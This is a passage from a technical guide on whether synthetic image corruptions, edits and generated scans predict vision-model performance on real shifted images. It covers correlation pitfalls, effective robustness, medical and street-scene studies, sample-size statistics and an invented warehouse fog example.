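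MedScope-4B kept its lead across four editing tools and rarely denied a lesion after a control edit. Gurram and colleagues then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without. It scored 0.243, the same as its base model, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466. The controls had shown that the model wasn't simply detecting edits, but the way it had learned to distinguish erased polyps from intact ones gave it no advantage on real footage.

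## Checking a synthetic test against real images

Controls can show that editing alone doesn't explain a drop in performance, but they can't replace a test on real images, as the case of MedScope-4B illustrates. To find out whether a synthetic test predicts how models behave on real images, a tester needs a real shifted set, meaning photographs or scans that differ from the original test set in the same way the synthetic images do. For a test with added snow, these could be photographs taken in winter.

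Real image sets can also differ in ways other than the one being tested. Winter photographs may come from another city or a worse camera, and a hospital may use its new scanner mainly for the sickest patients. If the synthetic and real tests disagree, the error is not always in the synthetic one.

### Direction, size and ranking

A synthetic test may correctly predict whether performance falls or rises, how much it changes, or which models suffer most. Suppose model $i$ has a drop of $d_i$ on the synthetic images and $e_i$ on the real ones. To check the direction, the tester counts how often $d_i$ and $e_i$ have the same sign. The usual measure for size is the mean absolute error over $n$ models:

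$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert d_i-e_i\rvert$$

For ranking, Kendall's $\tau$ compares every pair of models. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both tests and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Identical rankings give a rank correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Many studies also report the Pearson correlation $r$, which measures how closely the pairs of drops follow a straight line.

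These measures can disagree. If three models lose 4, 6 and 8 points on synthetic images and 12, 18 and 24 on real ones, both $r$ and $\tau$ are 1, but the synthetic test understates the losses by two thirds. If they lose 10, 11 and 12 points on synthetic images and 12, 11 and 10 on real ones, the synthetic losses are off by only 1.3 points on average, but the ranking is backwards. A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier is safe on a new scanner needs the size of the loss, while a developer choosing between classifiers mainly needs the ranking.

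### Why good models score well on both sets

Many studies correlate levels of performance, such as accuracy on synthetic snow and on real snow, instead of changes in performance. The correlation can be high even when the synthetic test measures nothing about snow, because a generally better model scores well on both sets.

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the original images. Its levels are $a-d$ on the synthetic images and $a-e$ on the real ones, so both contain $a$. If $a$, $d$ and $e$ vary independently from model to model, with standard deviations $\sigma_a$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_e$, the correlation between the levels is

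$$r=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_d^2)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2)}}$$

Suppose original accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points across the models, and the synthetic and real drops each have a standard deviation of 4 points and are independent of each other and of original accuracy. Accuracy on the synthetic test and accuracy on the real one then have a correlation of 64/80 = 0.8, even though the synthetic drop does not help predict the real drop.

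Correlating changes in accuracy removes this effect but can introduce another. The synthetic and real drops are both measured from the same original accuracy, so if the original test set overstates a model's accuracy by one point by chance, both drops will be one point too large. If this error and the two true drops are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of one point across models, the measured drops will have a correlation of 0.5. The error partly cancels when the synthetic images are edits of the same originals. A tester can avoid the problem by splitting the originals in half and calculating each drop from a different half.

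Accuracy levels are still the right thing to compare if the aim is to pick the model that is most accurate in snow. But accuracy on clear photographs may predict accuracy in snow just as well as the synthetic score does, so the synthetic test is worth running only if it predicts better.

### Effective robustness

A model's drop in accuracy also depends on its original accuracy, as the conflict between ImageNet-C's two error measures showed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Taori and colleagues, gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5.

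Their solution was to ask how accurate a model with a given original accuracy would normally be on the shifted set. They fitted a line to 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, after a logit transform of both accuracies, and used it as the baseline $\beta$. A model $f$ with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_1$ on the original set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ on the shifted one has an effective robustness of

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

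Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the original set usually score 68% on the shifted set, and those that score 90% usually score 81%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −5.

A training method can raise effective robustness by lowering original accuracy, so they also measured relative robustness, which is the gain in shifted accuracy over the same model trained without the method. In a test on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that on average they were less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

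The study covered 204 models. Among those with special training or extra data, effective robustness on image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. No single synthetic test consistently predicted robustness to all the real shifts, although brightness and Gaussian blur did better than most.

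This was an important warning in 2020, when many researchers treated a gain on ImageNet-C as a gain in general robustness. It is weaker evidence about whether synthetic snow predicts real snow, because ImageNetV2 was not designed to test snow or blur. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test set also predicted ordinary models' ImageNetV2 scores almost perfectly, which left little effective robustness to predict. Synthetic training did help on some real shifts. For example, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

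The choice of real images matters too. ImageNet-A contains only real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Among models better than that ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A set chosen for difficulty, whether real or generated, is a poor measure of how much accuracy normally drops.

Measuring effective robustness also requires enough ordinary models to fit a baseline, which testers in a specialised field rarely have. Using this measure can change how models rank. DeiT3 has a lower relative corruption error than ConvNeXt on CNS-Bench, but ConvNeXt ranked higher when Dünkel and colleagues corrected for the link between original and shifted accuracy.

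### Scans from other machines

Stammel and colleagues used their structural causal model to redraw each scan as if it came from another scanner or from a patient of the other recorded sex. They then compared the resulting changes in performance with those on real scans.

The X-ray classifiers detected pneumonia, and the mammogram classifiers sorted images into four categories of breast density. The researchers trained the X-ray classifiers on images from one scanner manufacturer or one recorded sex and tested them on images from the other. In a combined experiment, both changed at once, for example from men scanned on Philips machines to women scanned on machines from IDC, the other manufacturer. They trained all the mammogram classifiers on images from one type of scanner and tested them on images from three others. For each training group, they trained three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121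 and ViT-B/16) with three random seeds each.

The researchers matched each real X-ray set to the original test set by pneumonia status and age group, and each mammogram set by breast density. They scored the X-ray classifiers by average precision, which summarises how many of a classifier's positive calls are correct as its threshold varies. This score depends on how common the disease is, and random guessing scores about the share of patients who have it. Without matching, moving from a group with 6% pneumonia to one with 2% would lower the score even if the scanner had no effect.

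For comparison, they applied five classical perturbations to the original test images: gamma correction (which changes the midtones), increased contrast, increased brightness, sharpening and Gaussian blur. The table shows how closely the synthetic changes followed the real ones.

| Real change | Classifier results compared | Counterfactual $r$ | Best classical $r$ | Counterfactual $\tau$ | Best classical $\tau$ | Counterfactual direction correct (%) |
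|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100 |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 | 83 |
| Both | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100 |
| Mammogram scanner | 27 | 0.69 | weaker | 0.53 | weaker | 96 |

The counterfactual test also had the smaller error in nine of the eleven comparisons. The next table gives the mean absolute errors, in points of average precision for X-rays and points of area under the ROC curve for mammograms.

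| Target | Counterfactual error | Smallest classical error | Perturbation with that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of men | 1.3 | 1.8 | Brightness |
| X-rays of women | 1.1 | 1.7 | Gamma |
| IDC scanner | 3.2 | 3.1 | Blur |
| Philips scanner | 1.7 | 4.1 | Sharpness |
| Men on Philips | 0.3 | 1.6 | Blur |
| Women on Philips | 0.8 | 1.1 | Brightness |
| Men on IDC | 0.9 | 1.3 | Brightness |
| Women on IDC | 3.2 | 8.3 | Sharpness |
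| Senograph 2000D mammograms | 3.1 | 3.3 | Gamma |
| Lorad Selenia mammograms | 0.7 | 0.4 | Contrast, sharpness or blur |
| Clearview CSm mammograms | 0.3 | 1.3 | Gamma |

For the Lorad scanner, all five perturbations predicted the real change better than the counterfactual test did. The perturbations caused little change themselves, so the real change must have been small, and almost any test that predicts no change would have done well. A prediction of no change would be a useful extra baseline in studies like this.

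Blur did slightly better for the IDC scanner, but it missed the direction of the change. Performance rose on that scanner, and only the counterfactual test showed the rise. This is also good evidence against artifacts as the main cause, since damage from the generator would normally lower performance. A tester wouldn't know in advance to choose blur, and for women on IDC scanners, blur had the largest error of all, at 12.2 points.

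The weakest result is for the Senograph 2000D. If the perturbations caused almost no change, the real drop was about 3 or 4 points, and the counterfactual test probably captured only a small part of it. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their test underestimates drops on mammograms, and they recommend it for comparing robustness, not for predicting exact performance in a clinic.

### A high correlation from two groups

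For X-ray scanners, the correlation of 0.93 looks much better than the $\tau$ of 0.49, probably because the 18 results form two groups. Nine are for classifiers moved to Philips scanners, which generally got worse, and nine are for classifiers moved to IDC scanners, which generally got better. A test that correctly predicts the direction of change for each group will have a high correlation even if it can't rank the classifiers within either group.

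The 18 results form 153 pairs, of which 81 combine a result from each group and 72 come from the same group. If every classifier got worse on Philips and better on IDC, the test put all 81 mixed pairs in the right order, because it always predicted the right direction. Even if it ordered the other 72 at random, $\tau$ would be about 81/153 = 0.53, slightly more than the reported 0.49. There is therefore no sign that the test could predict which of two classifiers would handle the same change of scanner better.

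The other X-ray results are more encouraging. For recorded sex, a $\tau$ of 0.70 means that correctly ordered pairs outnumber incorrectly ordered ones by about 107. Mixed pairs can account for at most 81 of that difference, so at least 49 of the 72 pairs within a group were in the right order. The same calculation for the combined shift gives at least about 90 of 144. Reporting the correlation separately for each shift would have shown this directly.

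The results within a group aren't independent either, because they share architectures, training data and test images, so Stammel and colleagues give no p-values. Some of the real test sets also contain few sick patients (121 pneumonia cases for the Philips scanner and 65 for women on IDC), so the changes measured on real images are uncertain too.

The comparison with classical perturbations is somewhat unfair. The generator learned from unlabelled images from the target scanners, while each perturbation had one fixed severity, set without using those images. The classifiers had also been trained on images with colour changes and blurring. A stronger baseline would use the same unlabelled images to choose the brightness, contrast and blur that best imitate the new scanner. If this did nearly as well, a hospital might not need a causal model.

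With the mammograms, the perturbations also could not capture any differences between scanners in the real drops. Each perturbation was applied to the same original images for all three target scanners, so it gave the same predicted change for a given classifier on all of them.

### Simulated and real weather on the street

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), a study of street scenes, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about simple corruptions. They studied semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mostly in ordinary weather. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and on ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken in fog,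 rain or snow, or at night.

They scored the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a category overlap, divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over all categories. The table gives the correlation between scores across models.

| Corrupted images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
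| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, so researchers don't need to photograph the real conditions. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the correlations are between levels of performance. The study includes 26 combinations of architecture and backbone on Cityscapes, ranging from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). Models that differ this much in quality would produce a substantial correlation even if the corruptions measured nothing specific to weather.

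*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, supports this concern. Its summary reports a strong positive correlation between performance on ordinary images and on corrupted ones, both for segmentation models and for object detectors.

A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. It estimates the link between synthetic scores $s$ and real scores $t$ after removing what original performance $a$ explains in each:

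$$r_{st\cdot a}=\frac{r_{st}-r_{sa}\,r_{ta}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sa}^2)(1-r_{ta}^2)}}$$

If original mIoU correlated at 0.87 with both the synthetic and the real scores, their partial correlation would be almost zero, since 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.757. Both 0.87 values are invented but plausible for such a mixed group of models.

The separate weather results are more informative. Snow has the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that the synthetic snow doesn't look much like real snow. Synthetic frost predicts results in real fog better than synthetic fog does. The frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of ice over the image, which has no obvious reason to resemble fog. It may separate good models from bad ones more clearly.

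ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so its low figure is weak evidence of how well image processing can simulate night. A corruption that darkened pictures would be a fairer test. The study also used only severity 3, on the grounds that severity 1 is too weak and severity 5 too strong, so a different fog setting might have done better.

### Why the two studies differ

Results from simple image processing correlated with real changes at about 0.47 at most in the X-ray study, and with real performance at 0.759 in the street study. Part of the difference is probably because the X-ray study compared changes in performance, while the street study compared performance levels. The X-ray classifiers were also more alike, with three architectures trained in the same way, so there was less variation in overall quality to raise the correlation.

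The tasks also differ. ImageNet-C's snow is meant to look like real snow, and a program can partly copy how snow changes the look of a street, whereas sharpening an X-ray isn't meant to imitate any particular scanner. A low correlation for sharpening therefore wouldn't contradict a high one for snow, even if both studies had compared changes.

To help settle the matter, the researchers could reanalyse the results by subtracting each segmentation model's synthetic and real scores from its score on ordinary Cityscapes images, then correlating the two drops across models. The ACDC photographs show similar places but are not matched to the Cityscapes ones, so clear-weather images from the ACDC locations would be a better baseline for the real drop.

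Odunlami and colleagues found an even higher correlation between error levels on generated and real images. They trained 90 architectures from 14 families on generated pictures of big cats and bears, then measured their errors on new generated pictures and on real photographs. For pictures from Qwen-Image, the synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in the real error ($r^2=0.92$), a correlation of about 0.96. This is reassuring, given that a network they had specially constructed failed on nearly every photograph.

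But the 90 networks differed in size and design, and a network that is poor at telling lions from leopards will be poor at it on both kinds of image. The networks were also trained only on generated images, whereas the models in most stress tests were trained on photographs. The result suggests that a generated test set can identify much weaker models, but it doesn't show that adding snow to generated images measures the effect of real snow.

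### Generated snow and photographed snow

Dünkel and colleagues compared CNS-Bench's generated weather images with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by type of difficulty. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training images, which cover ten categories, and generated images of the same categories in snow, fog and rain.

Accuracy on the generated images stayed around 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. Even at 3.0, the strongest setting, it was higher than accuracy on the real photographs, which was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog.

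The researchers suggest that the real photographs are harder for reasons unrelated to the weather. Some objects are partly hidden or cut off by the frame, and the images vary in size, noise and quality. The example photographs show some of these problems, so the explanation is plausible.

The generated weather may also be too mild. In the main version of CNS-Bench, people often couldn't clearly see the requested shift, especially at the lower scales, whereas a real photograph labelled as snowy presumably has visible snow. Typical objects and angles could also make the generated pictures easier at every scale. All of these causes could be at work, and comparing accuracy levels can't separate them.

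It would help to test the classifier on clear-weather photographs from the same sources as the snowy ones. If it scored 75% on those, real snow would lower accuracy by only about 5 points, and the researchers' explanation would look right. If it scored 95%, the generated snow would be much too weak. People could also rate how heavy the snow is in both sets, and the tester could then compare images with similar ratings.

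Fog was the hardest kind of weather in both sets, but the accuracy on real fog is based on only 24 photographs. The classifier got 15 of them right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 79%. The original dataset labels its weather photographs only as "weather", so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort them into snow, fog and rain and checked the results by eye, but 129 of the 500 photographs remained unsorted.

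Some recent work tries to match the severity of synthetic weather to real weather before testing. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, uses two appearance statistics for rain and two for snow. Each synthetic severity has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those statistics in real bad-weather photographs. This check would catch snow that is far too faint, but *CrowdCC* notes that it doesn't show whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

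Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, match simulated rain to real rain for driving tests, partly by its effect on a sensor. Their method considers the rain's intensity and drop sizes, then corrects the result using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The correction uses the number of points the lidar receives from a target and how strongly they reflect. Matching the effect on a sensor makes sense when the rain disturbs that sensor. But if a tester adjusts severity until the tested model's performance falls as much on synthetic images as on real ones, the agreement is no longer evidence that the test works. Such evidence would require a different model or a different set of photographs.

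### Cars, drones and a robot arm

Real-world checks of driving simulations have so far mostly confirmed the direction of an effect. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) covers more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a small number of trials with a real vehicle. Perception got worse in the real trials, as expected from the simulations. However, the researchers also used those trials to calibrate the simulation, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

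*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four systems for finding road debris in drone images, using 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. Every system had a lower F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, on the synthetic images. The difference ranged from 0.076 for Gemini to 0.205 for Rex-Omni. Because it varied by almost 0.13, a tester couldn't correct the synthetic scores by subtracting a fixed amount, and a synthetic test could reverse the order of two systems whose real scores differ by less than that. The researchers collected the two sets independently, so different scenes may explain some of the variation.

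Paired scenes avoid that difficulty. Virtual KITTI 2 recreates drives from KITTI, a dataset of real driving, frame by frame and from the same camera positions. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses these pairs to compare three fixed models, one that predicts the steering angle, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. The related *C-DFF* (2026) tests whether such models rely on the same parts of a scene in both versions. It found that this reliance shifted between real and rendered images and differed between models. For example, a steering model could get the right angle from the lane markings on a real road and from the kerb on a rendered one, and its outputs would agree until a test removed the lane markings.

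In the most thorough recent check, a robotics study called *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a robot arm would perform under 12 changes to its surroundings, including coloured lights, a different table colour, new objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. They tested two policies, which are networks that turn camera images into movements. Without these changes, each policy grasped the right object in about 65% of trials.

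They used the image generator Imagen 3 to edit 100 camera images for each change. For each image, it produced four versions, and a vision-language model picked the best or rejected them all. A still image can't show whether a grasp would succeed, so the researchers measured how far the policy's internal description of the edited image lay from its descriptions of normal ones. They set a threshold on this distance so that about 35% of normal images exceeded it, in line with the normal failure rate. If a share $\alpha$ of the edited images exceeded the threshold, the predicted success rate was

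$$R\approx 1-\alpha$$

They then made all 12 changes in the laboratory and ran at least 20 trials of each with both policies, more than 500 in all. The predicted and real rankings of the changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. Moving the table by a few centimetres lowered one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. The method had predicted that moving the table would matter far more.

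Ranking by success rate gives the same order here as ranking by change in success rate, because every comparison is within one policy, which has a single normal success rate. The results therefore don't have the problem that affects the street study. But they show only that edited images can be used to rank conditions for one policy, not that they can be used to rank many policies under one condition.

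The predicted success rate was off by an average of 10 points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of this size as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That seems right for the first policy but is harder to accept for the second, since chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points if every prediction were perfect.

They also ran the same calculation on real camera images of the changed scenes. The rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8, and the average errors were 20 and 21 points, so the real images gave no better predictions overall than the edited ones. There were only about 20 real images per change, so these figures are noisier, but the result suggests that editing artifacts weren't the main source of error. This is despite the generator changing the colour of the light without changing the shadows and sometimes drawing a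 new object differently for each camera.

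## Choosing a method, sizing the test and reporting it

No method suits every property, so a tester should first decide which property to test, then pick the method that can change it with the fewest side effects.

| Question | Method | Reason | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sensor noise, blur or compression cause errors? | Fixed suite | A short program can imitate this damage and leaves the subject alone | Originals with little compression; a few pictures from the real camera to set the severity |
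| Do viewpoint or size cause errors? | 3D engine | An engine can show any side of an object at any size, while a photograph shows one | Several 3D models per category; photographs of a few rebuilt scenes |
| Do backgrounds or weather cause errors? | Edited photographs | The object can stay the same, and each edited image has an original to compare with | A generator that can make the change; placebo edits; people to check labels; real photographs of the new conditions |
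| Will performance change on another scanner or at another site? | Causal generator | Differences between scanners are hard to put into words, but a generator can learn them from scans | Many scans labelled by scanner, including the target scanner; real scans with a similar mix of patients |
| What failures has nobody thought of? | Search with generated images | A generator can try combinations that nobody has photographed | Captions, an object detector and a surrogate model; new images to estimate the failure rate; real photographs of the same scenes |

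If a few hundred labelled images from the new conditions already exist, the tester should start with those. Synthetic images are more useful when the conditions are rare or haven't occurred yet, or when the tester wants to know which of several differences causes the errors.

Fog could go in two of these rows, since a program that knows the distances can add it without a generator.

### What the images cost

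A fixed suite takes almost no time or money per image. For the other methods, this table scales the published times and prices to 1,000 images. The times assume one GPU.

| Method | Per image | Per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| PUG, rendered | about 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Goldilocks, three rounds | 1.68 minutes | 28 hours |
| LANCE, one edit | 19.35 minutes | 13 days |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B, hosted editor | from $0.014 | from $14 |
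| Nano Banana 2.1, hosted editor | $0.034 | $34 |
| FLUX.2 max, hosted editor | from $0.07 | from $70 |
| Nano Banana Pro, hosted editor | $0.134 | $134 |

The rendering time is for a V100, an older graphics processor. *PUG* reports that 64 of them rendered the roughly 200,000 pictures of PUG: Animals in about an hour. That time excludes the work of finding the 3D models and building the scenes, which probably takes far longer than the rendering. Sivakumar and colleagues measured the Goldilocks and LANCE times on processors newer than the V100.

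The Nano Banana prices are Google's as of October 2026, for images of about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Both models cost half as much if the tester can wait for batch processing. The FLUX.2 prices come from Black Forest Labs' *Overview* of July 2026, and the company's *Pricing* page now lists a newer model, FLUX 3 Image. Another version, FLUX.2 dev, can be run on the tester's own computer, but only for non-commercial use. OpenAI charges $30 per million image tokens produced by GPT-Image-2.6, according to its *Flagship models* price list, so the cost of an image depends on its size and quality.

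Rejected edits cost money too. At $0.034 per edit and a 38.8% success rate, the best in *Peel, Don't Whack*, each usable image costs about 9 cents. Checking the images is likely to cost more than editing them. If two people each spend 15 seconds on every image, checking 1,000 images takes more than eight hours of work in total.

### Counting the answers that change

When every changed image has an original, the tester can sort the pairs by whether the model was correct before and after the change. In an invented example, a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 photographs and one edited version of each.

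| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 820 | 65 |
| Wrong before | 35 | 80 |

Accuracy falls from 88.5% to 85.5%. Only the 100 answers that changed contribute to the drop. Let $b$ be the number that went from right to wrong, $c$ the number that went from wrong to right, and $n$ the number of pairs:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{b-c}{n}=\frac{65-35}{1000}=3\text{ points}$$

McNemar's test asks whether the imbalance between $b$ and $c$ could be chance. If the edits had no effect on accuracy overall, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

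$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{30}{10}=3$$

A value this far from zero would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The test doesn't show how large the drop is, so the tester also needs a confidence interval. The standard error, which measures how much the drop would vary between samples of photographs, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 1.0 point, and the 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.0 to 5.0 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent instead of paired would give a wider interval of 0.1 to 5.9 points. The same calculation works for a corrected drop, with placebo edits as "before" and target edits as "after".

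To compare two models' drops, the tester should subtract one model's drop from the other's for each photograph, then calculate the average and standard error of those differences. The two drops may not differ significantly even if one is statistically significant and the other isn't.

If few answers change, the coin-toss calculation needs a more exact version. Suppose nine answers get worse and two get better. The standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.065, and the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of exactly that split, gives 0.039. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The mid-p test's actual false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The exact test's rate was below 3% in 88% of the scenarios, so it misses real effects unnecessarily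 often. The simple $z$ version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of them, but never by much.

Confidence intervals have a similar problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using normal-approximation intervals, like the one above, for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items. For paired results, it recommends a Bayesian interval that accounts for the correlation between the two sets of answers.

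### How many pairs to collect

The number of pairs depends on the smallest drop worth detecting, $\delta$, and the share of answers that change in either direction, $\psi$. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for two language models answering the same questions, and it applies equally to one vision model and two versions of each image:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

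The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size $\delta$. For a 3-point drop when 10% of answers change,

$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.10-0.0009)}{0.0009}\approx 865$$

| Drop to detect | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 3 points | 430 | 865 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |

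Detecting a drop one third the size requires about nine times as many pairs. An edit that changes many answers in both directions also requires a larger test, even if the drop is the same. A pilot with about 100 photographs gives a rough value for $\psi$.

Test images generated from text alone would be unpaired, and detecting the 3-point drop in the example would then take about 1,970 images in each group. Kotawala found a similar saving from pairing in 40 real comparisons of language models, where it reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15. Some common sample-size calculators are made for unpaired groups, and adapting their output by hand can lead to errors. In one of Kotawala's examples, a shortcut gave 515 pairs when the correct number was 1,028.

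Small tests can detect only large drops. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) made 28 comparisons between ways of running language models, each on 150 paired questions, and the median standard error was 2.6 points. At that standard error, a true difference must be about 7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A tester who finds "no significant drop" on 150 pairs should report the confidence interval, because it may include a serious drop.

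### Several edits of one photograph

The formula counts independent pairs. Four edits of one photograph aren't independent, because they share an original answer and whatever makes that photograph easy or hard. If each photograph has $m$ edits and the correlation between their drops is $r$, the required number of edits grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)r$$

With four edits per photograph and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 2.5, so 1,200 edits of 300 photographs provide about as much information as 480 edits, each of a different photograph. Adding more photographs is therefore usually more useful than adding more edits of each.

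To get a confidence interval, the tester can average within each photograph and then use a bootstrap. The program draws photographs at random with replacement, keeps all the edits of each one together, and calculates the drop. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way.

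Photographs can also belong to larger groups, such as scans of one patient or video frames from one day. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) advises resampling the largest independent unit, which for documents might be the supplier. Grouping can change conclusions. In Kotawala's analysis of nine neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard, the test was too small to separate four pairs when every question counted as independent, and too small to separate six when questions were grouped by subject.

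Running many tests also produces false positives. Testing 40 classifiers on 14 shifts, for example, takes 560 comparisons, and about 28 would look significant at the 5% level even if no shift had any effect. Holm's method controls for this. The tester sorts the $k$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The list has to include every comparison, even those the tester doesn't plan to publish.

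### The sampling error of LANCE's drops

Prabhu and colleagues report accuracies but not how many answers changed, so the paired standard error can't be calculated from their paper. Treating the two sets as independent gives a rough substitute. With accuracy $p_0$ on the originals and $p_1$ on the 781 edits,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{576}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{781}}$$

The 576 is the number of originals that the published percentages fit.

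| Model | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 10.3 |
| ViT-B | 6.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 to 10.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 8.2 |
| CLIP | 8.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 to 13.3 |

All four drops are probably real, meaning that the models do worse on edits like these. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because the largest gap, 3.7 points between CLIP and ConvNeXt, is about the size of its standard error (3.4 points, calculated the same way).

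A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals. If 15% of ResNet-50's answers changed, 576 independent pairs would give a standard error of 1.6 points. Including several edits of the same photograph would widen the interval again. A claim about ImageNet in general would also need a wider interval, because the test covers only 15 hand-picked categories. None of these intervals accounts for label damage, and adding photographs wouldn't reduce it.

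### A warehouse camera in fog

In this invented case, a classifier recognises pallets, drums and crates at a loading bay. The company wants to use it at a cold store, where the walls look different and fog forms when the doors open. The managers decide in advance to accept fog or the new background only if the whole 95% interval for the drop it causes is below 5 points.

The tester wants to detect a 3-point drop. In a pilot, about 10% of answers change, and the filter rejects an edit for about a quarter of the photographs. The test needs 865 photographs after filtering, or 865/0.75 ≈ 1,150 before it, so the tester collects 1,200, each from a different delivery.

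For fog, a program is enough. The camera is fixed and loads stop at a marked spot, so the tester can measure the distances once and use Kar and colleagues' fog formula. To choose the severity, the tester puts a black-and-white board 10 metres from a camera in the cold store. Fog of thickness $\beta$ reduces the contrast between the two colours by a factor of $e^{-\beta d}$ at distance $d$. On a typical foggy morning, the contrast in the raw pixel values falls to 61% of its clear-air level, so

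$$\beta=-\frac{\ln 0.61}{10}\approx 0.05\text{ per metre}$$

The program applies this fog in memory, along with a thinner and a thicker version. It also runs with $\beta=0$ to confirm that the processing alone doesn't change the answers.

For the background, an editor replaces the surroundings of each load with the cold store's white panels and wet floor, and a placebo edit replaces them with another part of the old warehouse. The program pastes the original load back into both images, so they have the same kind of seam. At the standard price of Nano Banana 2.1, the 2,400 edits cost about $81.

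A vision-language model rejects edits with the wrong background or an extra object, leaving 930 photographs with both edits accepted. Two people check 300 of the accepted cold-store edits and find no wrong labels. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%, so wrong labels could explain at most about one point of the drop.

For the check on real images, the company's staff photograph 150 loads that are moving to the cold store anyway, first at the old warehouse and then at the cold store, both in clear air and in fog.

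| Comparison | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear original to synthetic fog, $\beta=0.05$ | 1,200 | 96 | 36 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 6.9 |
| Original to cold-store background | 930 | 82 | 27 | 5.9 | 3.7 to 8.1 |
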